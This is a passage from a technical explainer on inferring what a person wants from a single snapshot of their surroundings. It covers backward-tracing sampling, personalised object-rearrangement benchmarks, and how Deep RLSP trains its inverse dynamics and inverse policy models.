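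Suppose Alice could have reached her present cell from the west or the east, and would move into it with probability 0.8 from the west and 0.1 from the east. The correct total is 0.9. If the algorithm picks each side half the time, the weights are 1.6 and 0.2, which average 0.9 but vary a lot from sample to sample. With $\alpha = 3$, it picks the west 89% of the time, and the weights are 0.90 and 0.92. The expected weight is still exactly 0.9, and each sample is now close to it.

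A backward path could continue forever, so the algorithm also needs a stopping rule that does not favour short paths. It uses Russian roulette, which stops the path with probability $1/d$ before each backward step and divides the path's weight by the probability of stopping at exactly that length. With $d = 10$, a path stops after three steps 7.3% of the time, so the algorithm multiplies its weight by 13.7. The algorithm then weights the path in proportion to the prior probability that Alice started in the state where the path ended.

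That last factor is a problem when Alice could have started in only a few places. If she must have come through one of two doors, most backward paths will end in the middle of the room and contribute nothing. The algorithm can therefore simulate some paths forwards from the possible starts and store the states they visit. When a backward path reaches a stored state, the algorithm joins the two halves and weights the result by how often the stored paths passed through that state.

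These corrections keep the estimate unbiased, meaning its average over many runs equals the true likelihood. Chandra and colleagues checked their method against rejection sampling on a 4×4 grid, using 25,000 samples for each, and could not tell the two sets of likelihoods apart.

Picking a predecessor replaces both the inverse policy and the inverse environment dynamics model with one step. The learned models have to give accurate backward probabilities, including how often Alice was in each earlier state. With this algorithm, a poor choice of predecessors only makes the estimate noisier, because the weights correct for it using forward probabilities. The algorithm also adds up pasts of every length, so the observer doesn't have to guess a horizon $T$.

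### How many samples it takes

Chandra and colleagues report that ten samples per goal give results comparable to the 300,000 or more that Lopez-Brau and colleagues used in the 7×7 grid, a 30,000-fold reduction. This comparison overstates the new method's advantage, because rejection sampling does not need the 300,000 samples that the earlier group chose to run. A fairer test gives both methods ten samples. The table shows each method's error in that test, measured against the answer that backward tracing reaches with 1,000 samples. An error of 0 means identical probabilities, and 1 means no overlap.

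| Task | Rejection sampling | Backward tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, two possible starts | 0.063 | 0.026 |
| Grid, any start | 0.159 | 0.054 |
| Keys, none in hand | 0.409 | 0.108 |
| Keys, pink key in hand | 0.388 | 0.157 |
| Keys, green key in hand | 0.381 | 0.119 |
| Letter blocks | 0.985 | 0.358 |

In the keys tasks, locked doors block the way to the gem Alice wants, and she may have to fetch a key first. In the blocks task, Alice was spelling a word with six lettered blocks when something like a fire alarm interrupted her. The observer has to work out the word.

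Rejection sampling does well in the simple grid with two starts but worse in the harder tasks. In the blocks task, even 1,000 samples sometimes failed to produce one run that matched the scene. Backward tracing is far better there, but its estimates are still rough after ten samples. When Chandra and colleagues measured errors against 10,000 rejection samples instead, backward tracing remained ahead in the grid and keys tasks, but the gap narrowed, in one case to an error of 0.38 against 0.46 for rejection sampling.

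### Do people reason this way?

Both groups were mainly trying to explain human reasoning, so they compared their models' inferences with people's. In the first experiment by Lopez-Brau and colleagues, 40 participants looked at 23 crumb scenes and rated how likely each goal and door was. Their average ratings correlated with the model's probabilities at $r = 0.94$. The experimenters also fitted a regression to the participants' answers using only superficial features, such as the distance from the crumbs to each goal. Even with this fitting, its predictions correlated with the goal ratings at only $r = 0.49$.

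In the second experiment, another 40 people drew the path they thought the walker had taken. The proportion of drawn paths that led to each goal or began at each door closely matched the first group's ratings ($r = 0.89$). A third group saw two piles of crumbs and judged whether one or two people had been in the room. The model fitted these judgments less well ($r = 0.76$, 95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.91), perhaps because the task requires comparing explanations that involve one person with explanations that involve two. Chandra and colleagues recruited 200 participants for each of their grid, keys and blocks tasks and again found strong correlations.

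This is good evidence that people reconstruct events when they interpret a scene, but much weaker evidence that reconstruction recovers what real people want. Nobody had actually walked through the rooms. Lopez-Brau and colleagues told participants that the supposed walkers went directly to one goal, and they built the same assumption into the model.

People also take shortcuts. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner point out that someone who sees a messy room may decide its owner is disorganised without picturing any of the actions that made the mess. People can also work out what an object means once and then remember it, as with a small item left on a seat to show it is taken.

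### What the forward model has to provide

Backward tracing needs a program that can list every state that might have come just before a given one and calculate the probability of each move. It also needs a prior over starting states and a policy for every candidate goal.

In return, the program can handle much larger environments than RLSP's exact dynamic programming, because it ignores states that have no bearing on the snapshot. If all the vases in the thirty-vase room are intact, for example, Alice was in the same cell or one of the four neighbouring cells a moment ago, so the program has at most five predecessors to consider. Chandra and colleagues also run a route planner backwards from the goal and reuse its results, so they don't have to compute a policy for the whole environment in advance.

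The list of candidate goals has to be short, because the algorithm estimates a likelihood for each one separately. This is easy with three gems, but ten reward weights with five possible values each give almost ten million combinations. Chandra and colleagues suggest sampling the goals as well, but leave this to future work. Most of their examples also concern something a person is heading for, whereas much of what we want to infer from Alice's room is what she would rather leave alone.

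Continuous physics is a more serious obstacle. Chandra and colleagues tried their method on the cart-pole problem, in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. The snapshot shows the cart's position and the pole's angle, and the observer has to infer how fast each is moving. Rejection sampling cannot work here, because a random run has zero probability of passing exactly through the snapshot. Calculating the physics in reverse is difficult and often has no unique answer. They therefore trained a neural network to approximate the reverse dynamics, which is in effect a small learned inverse environment dynamics model. The inferred speeds looked sensible. When the pole had almost fallen over, the algorithm inferred that it was falling fast and that the cart was moving to catch it. But the cart-pole's state has only four numbers, so this result is little evidence that the method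 would work on larger systems.

Even a perfect model of the environment does not predict what Alice will do in it. In *MARPLE* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2024), an observer infers which of two agents in a simulated household caused a given state, such as a running washing machine. The observer watches both agents up to some point, so it has more evidence than a single snapshot. It then simulates 100 continuations for each agent, using the exact simulator and a policy learned from 5,000 recorded trajectories, and compares how often each agent causes the state.

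Jin and colleagues measured how much of the recording an observer had to see to reach 80% accuracy. Two human experts needed 48%. The best simulation, which also had sounds and descriptions of each agent's next subgoal, needed 58% in homes that appeared in its training data and 81% in new ones. The simulator was exact in both cases. The difference came mainly from the learned policy, which predicted actions less accurately in unfamiliar homes. An observer with an exact simulator therefore still has to learn a model of how the person acts, and that model may not carry over to new homes.

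### Predicting preferences from the scene

The second alternative resembles the shortcut with the messy room. In personalised object rearrangement, a task studied in household robotics, a robot has to put objects where a particular person would want them. The robot looks for patterns in how that person's things are arranged, without inferring the sequence of actions that produced the arrangement.

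General knowledge about homes is of limited use in this task. Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, asked 63 participants to arrange the same objects in a virtual kitchen and living room. On average, two participants shared only 27% of all the placements that either had made. Levi Richter, Mirsky and Glickman (2025), in *Break Out the Silverware*, tested general knowledge on its own by showing people a single photograph of a real kitchen and asking which of about 19 cupboards and drawers the owner kept a certain item in. People were right only about 30% of the time.

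*Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (Ramachandruni and Chernova, 2025) therefore gives the robot evidence about the individual. For its benchmark, PARSEC, 72 people each arranged six sets of household objects in one of 15 environments, such as a fridge or a pantry. The benchmark hides some objects from one arrangement, and a method must predict where that person put them. It may use the objects still in place, the same person's earlier arrangements, or both.

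Their own method, ContextSortLM, uses both. A language model first writes rules for each earlier arrangement. A second step merges the rules into one description that allows an object to have several acceptable places, because people often put the peanut butter on different shelves on different days. The language model then places the new objects by completing a list of pick-and-place commands that already contains the current scene. The scores below are the share of objects that each method put on the same surface as the user did.

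| Method | Evidence about the user | Familiar kind of environment | New kind of environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | Earlier arrangements and current scene | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| APRICOT, without questions to the user | Earlier arrangements and current scene | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| TidyBot, with one random example | One earlier arrangement | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| ConSOR | Current scene only | 0.37 | 0.31 |

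ConSOR, the closest match to an observer with a single state, did worst of these four and lost accuracy in new kinds of environment. The other three rely on a language model that was not trained on this dataset, so their scores are the same in both columns. But those methods still saw arrangements that the same user had made in the same environment, so their scores do not show how a robot would do on its first day in someone's home.

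An exact match is also a strict standard. Ramachandruni and Chernova asked 108 other people to rank the four methods' arrangements by how well they fitted the user's preferences, and found few significant differences.

A later system, APOLLO, uses a small model for much of this work. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (Collin and Ayub, 2026) trains the small model from scratch on one user's earlier arrangements in one environment. APOLLO consults a language model only when the small model's two best guesses are nearly tied. It scored 0.61 on PARSEC while sending 23% of the objects to the language model, compared with 0.59 for the small model alone.

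Collin and Ayub also built a harder benchmark, APOR, with whole rooms, several pieces of furniture, and objects that the user doesn't want in the room. APOLLO's score fell to 0.39 and ContextSortLM's to 0.25. ContextSortLM was better at choosing a place for objects that belonged in the room (0.30 against 0.25), but it recognised only 22% of the objects it should have left out, while APOLLO recognised 47%. A language model invented all the users in APOR, so these scores are weak evidence about real households. The scores on both benchmarks also come from old language models, and current ones may do better.

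None of these methods produces a reward function. A robot could use them to learn which shelf Alice's mugs go on, but not whether to take a longer route to protect her vase. Fashae and colleagues come closest, because they score an arrangement with a weighted sum of four features: how well items fit the space, how easy the most used ones are to reach, whether related items are together, and whether things are where most people would expect them. The score has the same form as $\theta^{\top}\phi(s)$, but the weights come from a questionnaire. For four selected participants, a planner using each participant's weights put between 40% and 90% of the objects where that participant had put them. An observer could try to infer such weights from a room instead, but would then again have to consider how the room came to look that way.

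### Accidents and intentions

In the model by Lopez-Brau and colleagues, a walker drops crumbs at a random point on the way to something else, so the observer can use them to infer the walker's goal without inferring that the walker wanted crumbs on the floor. A program that reads every object's position as a preference would also read accidental placements that way. Ramachandruni and Chernova report that a stray object in an earlier arrangement, such as a coffee mug left in the fridge, can mislead ContextSortLM.

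An observer who models slips can weigh the two explanations. Suppose that a person who wants mugs in the cupboard leaves a given mug in the fridge 2% of the time, that one person in a thousand wants mugs in the fridge, and that this person puts a given mug there 98% of the time. If one mug is in the fridge, a slip is about 20 times as likely as a real preference. If two mugs are in the fridge and slips are independent, a real preference is about 2.4 times as likely as two slips. The result depends heavily on the assumed rate of slips, which a forward model has to supply.

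Collin and Ayub tested the effect of mistakes by misplacing two of the ten objects already in a room. ContextSortLM's score fell from 0.243 to 0.229, and APOLLO's from 0.359 to 0.354. These small drops do not mean that either method identified the misplaced objects, because the experiment did not score this. The errors were also only in the current scene, so the earlier arrangements remained a reliable guide.

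Reconstruction can also help separate Alice's effects from everything else. In the blocks task, Chandra and colleagues' algorithm estimates which blocks the person touched, so an observer can discount the ones that were probably there all along. *Detecting the involvement of agents through physical reasoning* (Lopez-Brau, Kwon and colleagues, 2021) uses a physics engine to estimate how likely a scene is to arise naturally. When that likelihood is low, the observer infers that someone was involved. This is enough to distinguish a stack of stones from a rockfall, but to distinguish a deliberate act from a clumsy one, the observer needs a model of what people do by mistake.

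Learned inverse models have the same need. A backward rollout can include Alice absent-mindedly putting the mug in the fridge with the milk only if the training data contain similar slips. Otherwise, the inverse policy is likely to produce a rollout in which she puts the mug there deliberately.

### When learned inverse models are worth training

| | Sampling with a forward model | Predicting from the scene | Learned inverse models |
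|---|---|---|---|
| What the observer must have | Transition probabilities, a way to list predecessors, a short list of goals | Names of objects and surfaces | A simulator or recorded transitions |
| Data about behaviour | None if a planner can supply the policy, otherwise recordings | Ideally several earlier arrangements by the same person | Many transitions from an agent with suitable habits |
| Accidents | Separable if the forward model includes them | Easily mistaken for preferences | Separable if the training data include them |
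| What comes out | Probabilities of goals | Places for objects | Simulated pasts, from which to estimate a reward |

A forward model is also easier to reuse. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) describes a model with separate programs for physics and psychology. An observer using this model who moves from Alice's house to Bob's identical one can keep the physics program and replace the psychology program. An inverse environment dynamics model mixes physics and psychology, so a new agent may require new training.

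For these reasons, a practitioner who can list a state's predecessors and has only a few goals to compare should sample possible pasts from the forward model. Someone who only wants a robot to put the shopping away and has several examples of how the owner does it should predict from the scene.

Learned inverse models are worth training when the observer wants to infer a reward and the state is continuous or too detailed for anyone to list its predecessors. The simulated robots of Lindner and colleagues meet these conditions, and the simulator can produce as much data as training requires.

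If the forward model can calculate transition probabilities, a practitioner could combine the approaches by using a learned inverse model to propose predecessors and importance weights to correct its errors. This should work if the dynamics are noisy enough that a slightly wrong predecessor could still have led to the observed state. In a deterministic simulator, a slightly wrong predecessor usually leads to a different state and so gets zero weight, which means the quality of the reconstructed past depends entirely on how accurate the learned models are.

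## Training the inverse dynamics model and the inverse policy

Both inverse models learn from recorded transitions, each consisting of a state $s$, the action $a$ that an agent took there, and the next state $s'$. The inverse policy learns to predict $a$ from $s'$, and the inverse environment dynamics model learns to predict $s$ from $a$ and $s'$. Both use ordinary supervised learning, but the correct predictions depend on which agent's behaviour produced the transitions and how often that agent visited each state. A model that is accurate on its training data can therefore still make wrong predictions about Alice.

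### What the two models converge to

Suppose an agent with policy $\pi$ produced the records, and let $d(s)$ be the share of transitions that start in state $s$. The probability that a randomly chosen record contains $s$, $a$ and $s'$ is

$$p(s,a,s') = d(s)\;\pi(a \mid s)\;\mathcal{T}(s' \mid s,a)$$

Adding this up over every earlier state and action gives $d'(s')$, the share of transitions that end in $s'$. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an earlier state and action, given where the agent ended up, is the ratio of the two:

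$$p(s,a \mid s') = \frac{d(s)\;\pi(a \mid s)\;\mathcal{T}(s' \mid s,a)}{d'(s')}$$

Chelu, Precup and van Hasselt (2020), in *Forethought and Hindsight in Credit Assignment*, derive this for an agent that has acted long enough for $d$ to settle, so that $d$ and $d'$ are the same. Schroecker, Vecerik and Scholz (2019), in *Generative predecessor models for sample-efficient imitation learning*, also write it with a separate distribution for each time step. That version suits a short horizon better, because Alice's likely location a minute after she came in may differ from her likely location an hour later. A single network trained on all the time steps at once blends their distributions.

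Summing over the earlier states leaves the inverse policy:

$$\pi^{-1}(a \mid s') = \frac{\sum_{s} d(s)\;\pi(a \mid s)\;\mathcal{T}(s' \mid s,a)}{d'(s')}$$

Dividing the joint probability by the inverse policy leaves the inverse environment dynamics model:

$$\mathcal{T}^{-1}(s \mid a,s') = \frac{d(s)\;\pi(a \mid s)\;\mathcal{T}(s' \mid s,a)}{\sum_{\tilde{s}} d(\tilde{s})\;\pi(a \mid \tilde{s})\;\mathcal{T}(s' \mid \tilde{s},a)}$$

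The policy appears in both formulas, and Chelu and colleagues remark that telling the model which action the agent took doesn't generally remove it. If only one state could have led to $s'$ by action $a$, the policy and $d$ both cancel. The fraction is then 1 for any policy, and the model depends only on the environment's dynamics. If the agent ignores the state when it picks an action, as a purely random agent does, $\pi$ cancels but $d$ remains.

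A forward model doesn't depend in this way on the policy that generated its training data. In *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning*, Nagabandi, Kahn and colleagues (2017) could therefore train forward models on random actions and use them to make simulated robots walk, even though the random data looked nothing like walking. An inverse model trained on the same data would infer the past as if the agent had acted randomly.

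An inverse policy can be very different from the policy, as an example with a corridor of three cells shows. At each step the agent moves left or right, and it stays in place if it hits the wall at either end. If it moves left 90% of the time, in the long run it spends 89% of its time in cell 1, 10% in cell 2 and 1% in cell 3. When an observer finds it in cell 2, there is a 90% probability that its last move was "right", because it is in cell 1 much more often than in cell 3. An agent that moves left only half the time spends equal time in all three cells, and its last move into cell 2 is equally likely to have been "left" or "right". So the agent that moves left more often is less likely to have reached cell 2 by moving left. The inverse dynamics model for cell 2 is the same for both agents, because an agent whose last move was "right" must have come from cell 1.

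### An agent against the wall

At the end of the corridor, the inverse dynamics model also depends on the agent's habits, as in the wall example from *Forward-Backward Reinforcement Learning*. An agent that is in cell 1 after moving left either came from cell 2 or was already in cell 1 and bumped into the wall. Both pasts were certain to end in cell 1, so the transition function can't distinguish them, and the formula reduces to

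$$\mathcal{T}^{-1}(2 \mid \text{left}, 1) = \frac{d(2)\,\pi(\text{left} \mid 2)}{d(1)\,\pi(\text{left} \mid 1) + d(2)\,\pi(\text{left} \mid 2)}$$

If the data contain equally many visits to the two cells, and the agent is equally likely to move left from each, both pasts have a probability of 0.5. If the data contain three times as many visits to cell 2, perhaps because most of the recorded runs began there, the past starting in cell 2 has a probability of 0.75 and the other has 0.25, even though the wall and the agent's rule for moving are the same.

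| Visits to cell 2 and cell 1 | Chance of moving left from cell 2 and cell 1 | Came from cell 2 | Bumped into the wall | Output of a network that minimises squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | Equal | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 3 to 1 | Equal | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 1 to 1 | 90% and 10% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.90 |
| 3 to 1 | 10% and 90% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 |

The last column shows the result of training the network in the most common way, by minimising the squared difference between its output and the true earlier position. When the earlier position is equally likely to be 1 or 2, an output of 1 is right half the time and wrong by a whole cell otherwise, so its average squared error is 0.5. An output of 1.5 is always wrong by half a cell, so its average squared error is 0.25. Training therefore pushes the network towards 1.5, which is not a possible position. Using more data and a larger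 network only brings the output closer to 1.5.

*Mixture Density Networks* (Bishop, 1994) shows that networks trained with squared error generally learn to predict the average of the possible answers. The average of several correct answers may not be correct. This difficulty is typical of inverse problems, where the forward direction has one answer but the backward direction may have several.

The remedy is to have the network output probabilities. For states made of discrete values, *Forward-Backward Reinforcement Learning* does this separately for each number in the state. In its version of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, the state is a string of bits that records which pillar each disc is on, and the model outputs the probability that each bit went up, went down or stayed the same. Sampling each bit independently can still produce an impossible previous state. For example, if a disc on the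 third pillar was equally likely to have come from the first or the second, a quarter of the samples will put the disc on both of those pillars and another quarter on neither.

For continuous values, the simplest choice is a Gaussian, or bell curve. *Bidirectional Model-based Policy Optimization* (2020) uses a group of networks that each output the centre and width of a Gaussian for the previous state. A single wide Gaussian can express uncertainty, but near the wall its peak would still be at 1.5. Bishop's *mixture density network* outputs several Gaussians and a weight for each:

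$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_i(x)\; \mathcal{N}\big(y;\, \mu_i(x),\, \sigma_i(x)^2\big)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ is the quantity to predict, and the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1. In the second row of the table, a well-trained mixture would have a narrow peak at 1 with a weight of 0.25 and another at 2 with a weight of 0.75. A sample from it would almost always be close to a real cell.

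Bishop tried this on a two-link robot arm with a fully stretched length of 1. The task was to find joint angles that put the hand at a given point. The arm can reach many points with its elbow either up or down, and averaging the two solutions gives a straight arm whose hand overshoots the target. On 1,000 test points, the hand's root-mean-square error was 0.0578 with squared-error training and 0.0053 with a mixture of two Gaussians.

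Schroecker and colleagues use a more flexible method that generates the numbers in a state one at a time, drawing each from a distribution that depends on the numbers already generated. This helps keep the parts of a predicted past state consistent with each other.

### How Deep RLSP trains its dynamics model

Lindner and colleagues trained their models in the MuJoCo physics simulator on three simple bodies: a pole on a cart (Inverted Pendulum), a two-legged runner (Half-Cheetah) and a single hopping leg (Hopper). A state consists of the positions and velocities of the moving parts. The two inverse models have different designs because they solve different problems.

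| | Inverse environment dynamics model | Inverse policy |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The change from the present state back to the previous one | A mixture of five Gaussians over the last action |
| Network | 5 layers of 1,024 units | 3 layers of 512 units |
| Training data | 1,000 runs of a random policy | Stored states, with actions from the current policy |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| Schedule | Once, for 100 passes through the data | Again after every update of the policy |

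Random runs are easy to generate and require no knowledge of what Alice wants. Lindner and colleagues note that the data could also come from recordings of people playing in the environment or from a curiosity-driven agent. Since a random policy does not depend on the state, $\pi$ cancels out of the inverse dynamics model, and only the distribution of visited states can bias the model.

The network predicts the *change* in state because successive states are similar. Suppose a runner can be anywhere along a 20-metre track and moves about 5 centimetres per step. A network that outputs the present position as the previous one is wrong by only 0.25% of the track's length, even if it has learned nothing about running. If the network has to predict the change, the equivalent output is zero, and its error is as large as the change itself. Nagabandi and colleagues give this reason for forward models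 and add that the problem gets worse as the time between states shrinks. *Forward-Backward Reinforcement Learning* gives another reason. Changes tend to be small numbers around zero wherever the agent is, so a model that learned about movement near the start has a better chance of working near the goal. Lindner and colleagues found that their model also performed better when it predicted the change.

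They also *normalise* the inputs by subtracting each input's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The quantities to predict need similar treatment, because otherwise those with large numerical values dominate the squared error. If a joint's angle typically varies by 0.2 and its speed by 10, a 10% error in the speed counts 2,500 times as much as a 10% error in the angle. Nagabandi and colleagues normalise their data so that positions and velocities count equally.

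Lindner and colleagues add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to the inputs and target values during training to make the model more robust. In a backward rollout, the network's inputs are its own earlier predictions, which are always slightly wrong. With noisy training data, the network learns to give nearly the same output when its input is slightly off. Noise this small can only help with small errors, not with an input such as 1.5 for the number of a cell.

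Finally, they clip the outputs to the range of values in the training data. This stops the model from predicting, for example, a joint speed far above any in the random runs. Because clipping limits each number separately, the model can still predict an impossible combination of ordinary values, such as a runner whose foot is below the floor.

### Keeping the inverse policy up to date

Whenever Deep RLSP updates the reward weights, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to suit them, and by the formula above the inverse policy has to change too. The algorithm therefore retrains the inverse policy after every policy update, using a store of past transitions called a *replay buffer*:

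1. Draw a batch of 500 states from the buffer.
2. Sample an action for each state from the current policy.
3. Run the simulator for one step to find the next state.
4. Train the inverse policy to predict the action from that next state.

The inverse policy needs a mixture output because the last action is often uncertain. The current policy acts partly at random, and different actions from different places can lead to nearly the same state. Each of the five Gaussians has a fixed variance of 0.05, or a standard deviation of about 0.22. For a motor whose commands run from −1 to 1, this means the model can distinguish a hard push forwards from a hard push backwards, but not two pushes that differ by only 0.1.

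The procedure replaces the stored actions with newly sampled ones, so the factor $\pi$ in the formula is always current. The states still come from the buffer, so the factor $d$ can be out of date. In the three-cell corridor, this can reverse which move the inverse policy rates as more likely. Suppose an agent that moves left half the time filled the buffer, so that all the cells appear equally often, and the current policy moves left 90% of the time. For an agent in cell 2, the retrained inverse policy will give a 90% probability that the last move was "left". The correct probability is 10% if the agent has followed the current policy for a long time.

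Each figure is right in some situations. One step after starting in a random cell, the agent's last move would have been "left" with 90% probability. The buffer's contents therefore imply an assumption about how long Alice has been there and where she began. Lindner and colleagues accept this deliberately. To use a known starting distribution properly, they would have to train both inverse models only on runs of exactly $T$ steps from that distribution. Training on varied data loses this information, but it lets the algorithm work when nobody knows where Alice started, and it covers the kinds of states that backward rollouts will visit.

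Those states enter the buffer because Deep RLSP keeps adding its own simulated trajectories, both forward and backward. The backward ones may contain physically impossible steps, so the algorithm corrects every transition before storing it. It sets the simulator to $s$, executes $a$, and replaces $s'$ with the resulting state. For example, if a backward rollout in the corridor had the agent moving left from cell 3 to cell 1, the algorithm would store cell 2 as the next state.

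This stops errors in the inverse dynamics model from affecting later training, but it does not correct the backward rollouts that the algorithm uses to update the reward. It also keeps the earlier state $s$ even if no agent could have reached it. It requires a simulator that can start from any state, and no such simulator exists for a real kitchen.

Slightly outdated data need not be a serious problem. Schroecker and colleagues trained their predecessor models on data from several recent versions of a policy, and found that a short buffer improved efficiency without harming the final result. But the policy in their imitation task changed gradually, so this result is less reassuring for an observer whose estimate of what Alice wants has just changed sign.

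By contrast, Deep RLSP trains its inverse dynamics model only once. Lindner and colleagues tried updating it, together with the learned features, on data from the buffer, but performance did not improve and sometimes became much worse. They think the features changed so much that the other models lost what they had learned. Since they updated both components at once, the result doesn't show that retraining the dynamics model alone would hurt performance. *Recall Traces* (Goyal, Brakel and colleagues, 2018) splits its backward model into the same two parts to speed up ordinary reinforcement learning, and retrains both continually as the agent's behaviour changes.

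### Why a mixture did not help the dynamics model

Lindner and colleagues tried a mixture density network for the inverse dynamics model, but it did not improve the algorithm's performance, even though the wall example suggests that a single-valued output is a mistake. They suspect this is because both the dynamics and the inverse dynamics are "almost deterministic" in MuJoCo.

Their explanation fits the formula. If the state includes the angle and speed of a falling pole, and the observer knows how hard the cart just pushed, the pole could have had practically only one angle and speed a moment earlier. The probabilities then form a single spike, whose average is also its peak. A network trained with squared error and a mixture would therefore converge to the same answer, but the mixture has more to learn. The last action remains uncertain because it depends on the agent's choice as well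 as the physics, so the inverse policy still needs its mixture.

This remains a conjecture, since Lindner and colleagues judged the mixture by the performance of the whole algorithm. A more direct test would compare how much probability each version assigns to the true previous state in data that neither was trained on. If the mixture scored no better, the inverse dynamics really would be close to deterministic.

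By contrast, many household actions lead to states that could have come from several different pasts. When Alice wipes a table, the clean surface does not show where the crumbs were. When she pushes a drawer shut, it could have been open by any amount beforehand. Even a falling pole's past is ambiguous in a photograph, which does not show speeds. In such cases, the inverse dynamics model needs an output that can represent several pasts, and its training data need to reflect realistic habits. The success of a plain network on three simulated bodies is therefore little evidence that one would be enough in a home.

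Research on current world models helps only indirectly, because many of them use backward prediction for a different purpose. *Σ-LeWM* (2026) trains a forward model, a backward model and an action-inferring model together, but the latter two only shape the robot's internal representation of its surroundings. The robot plans with the forward model alone. *Agentic World Modeling* describes a similar role for action-inferring models, as an extra training signal that preserves information relevant to actions. A backward model can be useful as a training signal even if its predictions are too rough to simulate a past.

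### The pendulum that always fell over

Random runs provided enough training data for Half-Cheetah and Hopper, but not for Inverted Pendulum. When the cart moves at random, the pole falls almost immediately, so the data contain hardly any transitions with a balanced pole. But the observed state came from an agent that was good at balancing, so Lindner and colleagues added runs of an expert policy to the training data for this environment.

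Without the expert, the data may contain no transition that ends in $s'$. The numerator and denominator in the formulas are then both zero, so the data give no information about what preceded $s'$. The network still outputs a prediction, but it is extrapolating from fallen poles. *Forward-Backward Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a maze. A model trained near the entrance learns how the agent moves but not where the more distant walls are, so its imagined paths will probably go through them.

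Expert data solve the problem, but to record an expert balancing the pole, someone must already know that balancing is the goal, which is what the observer was supposed to infer. The pendulum is therefore weaker evidence for the method than the other two environments. The same difficulty would affect any state that takes skill to reach. For example, a robot that moved cards about at random would never build a house of cards, so inverse models trained on its data could not be used to infer how one was built.

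A simpler solution is possible if the simulator can start from any state. The practitioner could start it at the observed state, or at slight variations of it, and let a random policy act for a few steps. The pole would soon fall, but each run would begin with some transitions near balance, and nobody would need to know the goal. This would probably have been enough for the pendulum. But in ambiguous situations, such as the agent at the wall, it would bias the model, because the data would exaggerate how often an agent is near the observed state.

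### Checks before using the models

A practitioner should start by measuring the *held-out one-step error*, the error of single backward predictions on data not used in training. Nagabandi and colleagues set aside whole trajectories for this purpose. Setting aside random transitions would make the test too easy, because each would have nearly identical neighbours in the training data. The practitioner should also compare the error with a baseline, such as the error from assuming that nothing changed, because a model that barely beats the baseline has learned little even if its error is small.

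The average error can hide large errors in the states that matter most. At the wall, where two previous states are equally likely, a network trained with squared error can't get its average squared error below 0.25. If only 2% of the test transitions are like this and the network predicts the rest perfectly, the overall average is 0.005. It is therefore better to report the error separately for different kinds of states, particularly those where the agent touches something. A large error that persists with more data may mean that the past is ambiguous. If a mixture then gives the true previous states a clearly higher probability, the output format caused the error.

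The equivalent test for the inverse policy is the probability it assigns to the true last actions in new runs of the current policy. This test needs repeating after each policy update. A low one-step error is necessary for a good rollout but does not guarantee one, because errors can build up over many steps.

With a simulator, the practitioner can also replay the predicted past. To check one step, the practitioner sets the simulator to the predicted earlier state, executes the predicted action, and measures how far the result is from the state the prediction started from. Bishop's robot-arm test worked this way, feeding the predicted joint angles into the equations for the position of the hand. Deep RLSP already runs the same one-step simulation when it corrects transitions for its buffer, so recording the size of each correction would add almost no computation. To check a whole backward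 rollout, the practitioner starts the simulator at the earliest predicted state, executes all the predicted actions in order, and compares the last state with the observed one. If the environment has random outcomes, the practitioner repeats the replay many times and measures how often it ends near the observed state.

Replay is a good test for impossible steps, but some wrong predictions pass it. Suppose the corridor is continuous, with the wall just left of position 1. An agent that starts at 1.5 and moves left by one unit hits the wall and stops at 1. The replay ends where it should, even though 1.5 was only an average of two real previous positions. The same can happen wherever an action leads from different states to the same one, as when Alice shuts a drawer that could have been open by different amounts.

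Replay also tests only the physics, so a past in which Alice walks backwards through the house can still return to the observed state perfectly. To test whether the models have learned the agent's habits, the practitioner can hide the earlier states of some held-out transitions and compare the model's probabilities with what happened. If 75% of the transitions that end in cell 1 after a move left began in cell 2, the model should choose cell 2 about 75% of the time. This test measures how well the models match the agent that produced the held-out data. In Deep RLSP that agent is the current policy, which resembles Alice only to the extent that the current reward estimate is right.

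The remaining check is *coverage*, or whether the training data include the observed state and the states that backward rollouts pass through. A simple measure is the distance from each of these states to its nearest neighbour in the training data, compared with the typical nearest-neighbour distance within the data. If the observed state is ten times as far away as usual, the model is extrapolating. This check would have exposed the pendulum problem before any reward learning began. A held-out test on random runs would not have, because the test data would also contain only falling poles. The coverage check would also catch the agent at 1.5, since every recorded position in the corridor data is a whole number. Frequent clipping of the model's output is another warning sign, because it means that its predictions often fall outside the range of its data.

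## Estimating the reward from simulated pasts

With trained inverse models, an observer can simulate pasts that end in the observed state. Deep RLSP estimates reward weights by comparing these pasts with the behaviour of an agent that pursues the current estimate of the reward. It raises a feature's weight if the feature's total is higher in the simulated pasts than in the agent's behaviour, and lowers the weight if the total is lower.

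### Backward counts minus forward counts

Each estimate of the gradient takes three steps:

1. Start at the observed state $s_0$ and apply the inverse policy and the inverse environment dynamics model in turn, $T$ times. Add up the features of all the states in this backward rollout.
2. Go to the earliest state of that rollout, $s_{-T}$, and run the current policy forwards from there for $T$ steps in the simulator. Add up the features again.
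3. Subtract the forward counts from the backward counts, and average the difference over $N$ such pairs.

As a formula, this is

$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\sum_{t=-T}^{0}\phi\big(s_t^{\text{back},\,i}\big) - \sum_{t=-T}^{0}\phi\big(s_t^{\text{forward},\,i}\big)\right)$$

The forward runs must start where the backward ones end, because otherwise the difference would partly measure where the agent started. Suppose Alice's basket holds two apples, and in a backward rollout it held one apple a step ago and none the step before. The backward count of apples in the basket, summed over the steps, is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. An agent with no interest in apples, starting from the empty basket, might pick one on its last step, for a count of 1. The difference of 2 raises the weight on apples in the basket. If the forward run had started from the observed basket,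 its count would have been at least 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 even if the agent picked nothing, and the algorithm would have inferred that Alice dislikes having apples there.

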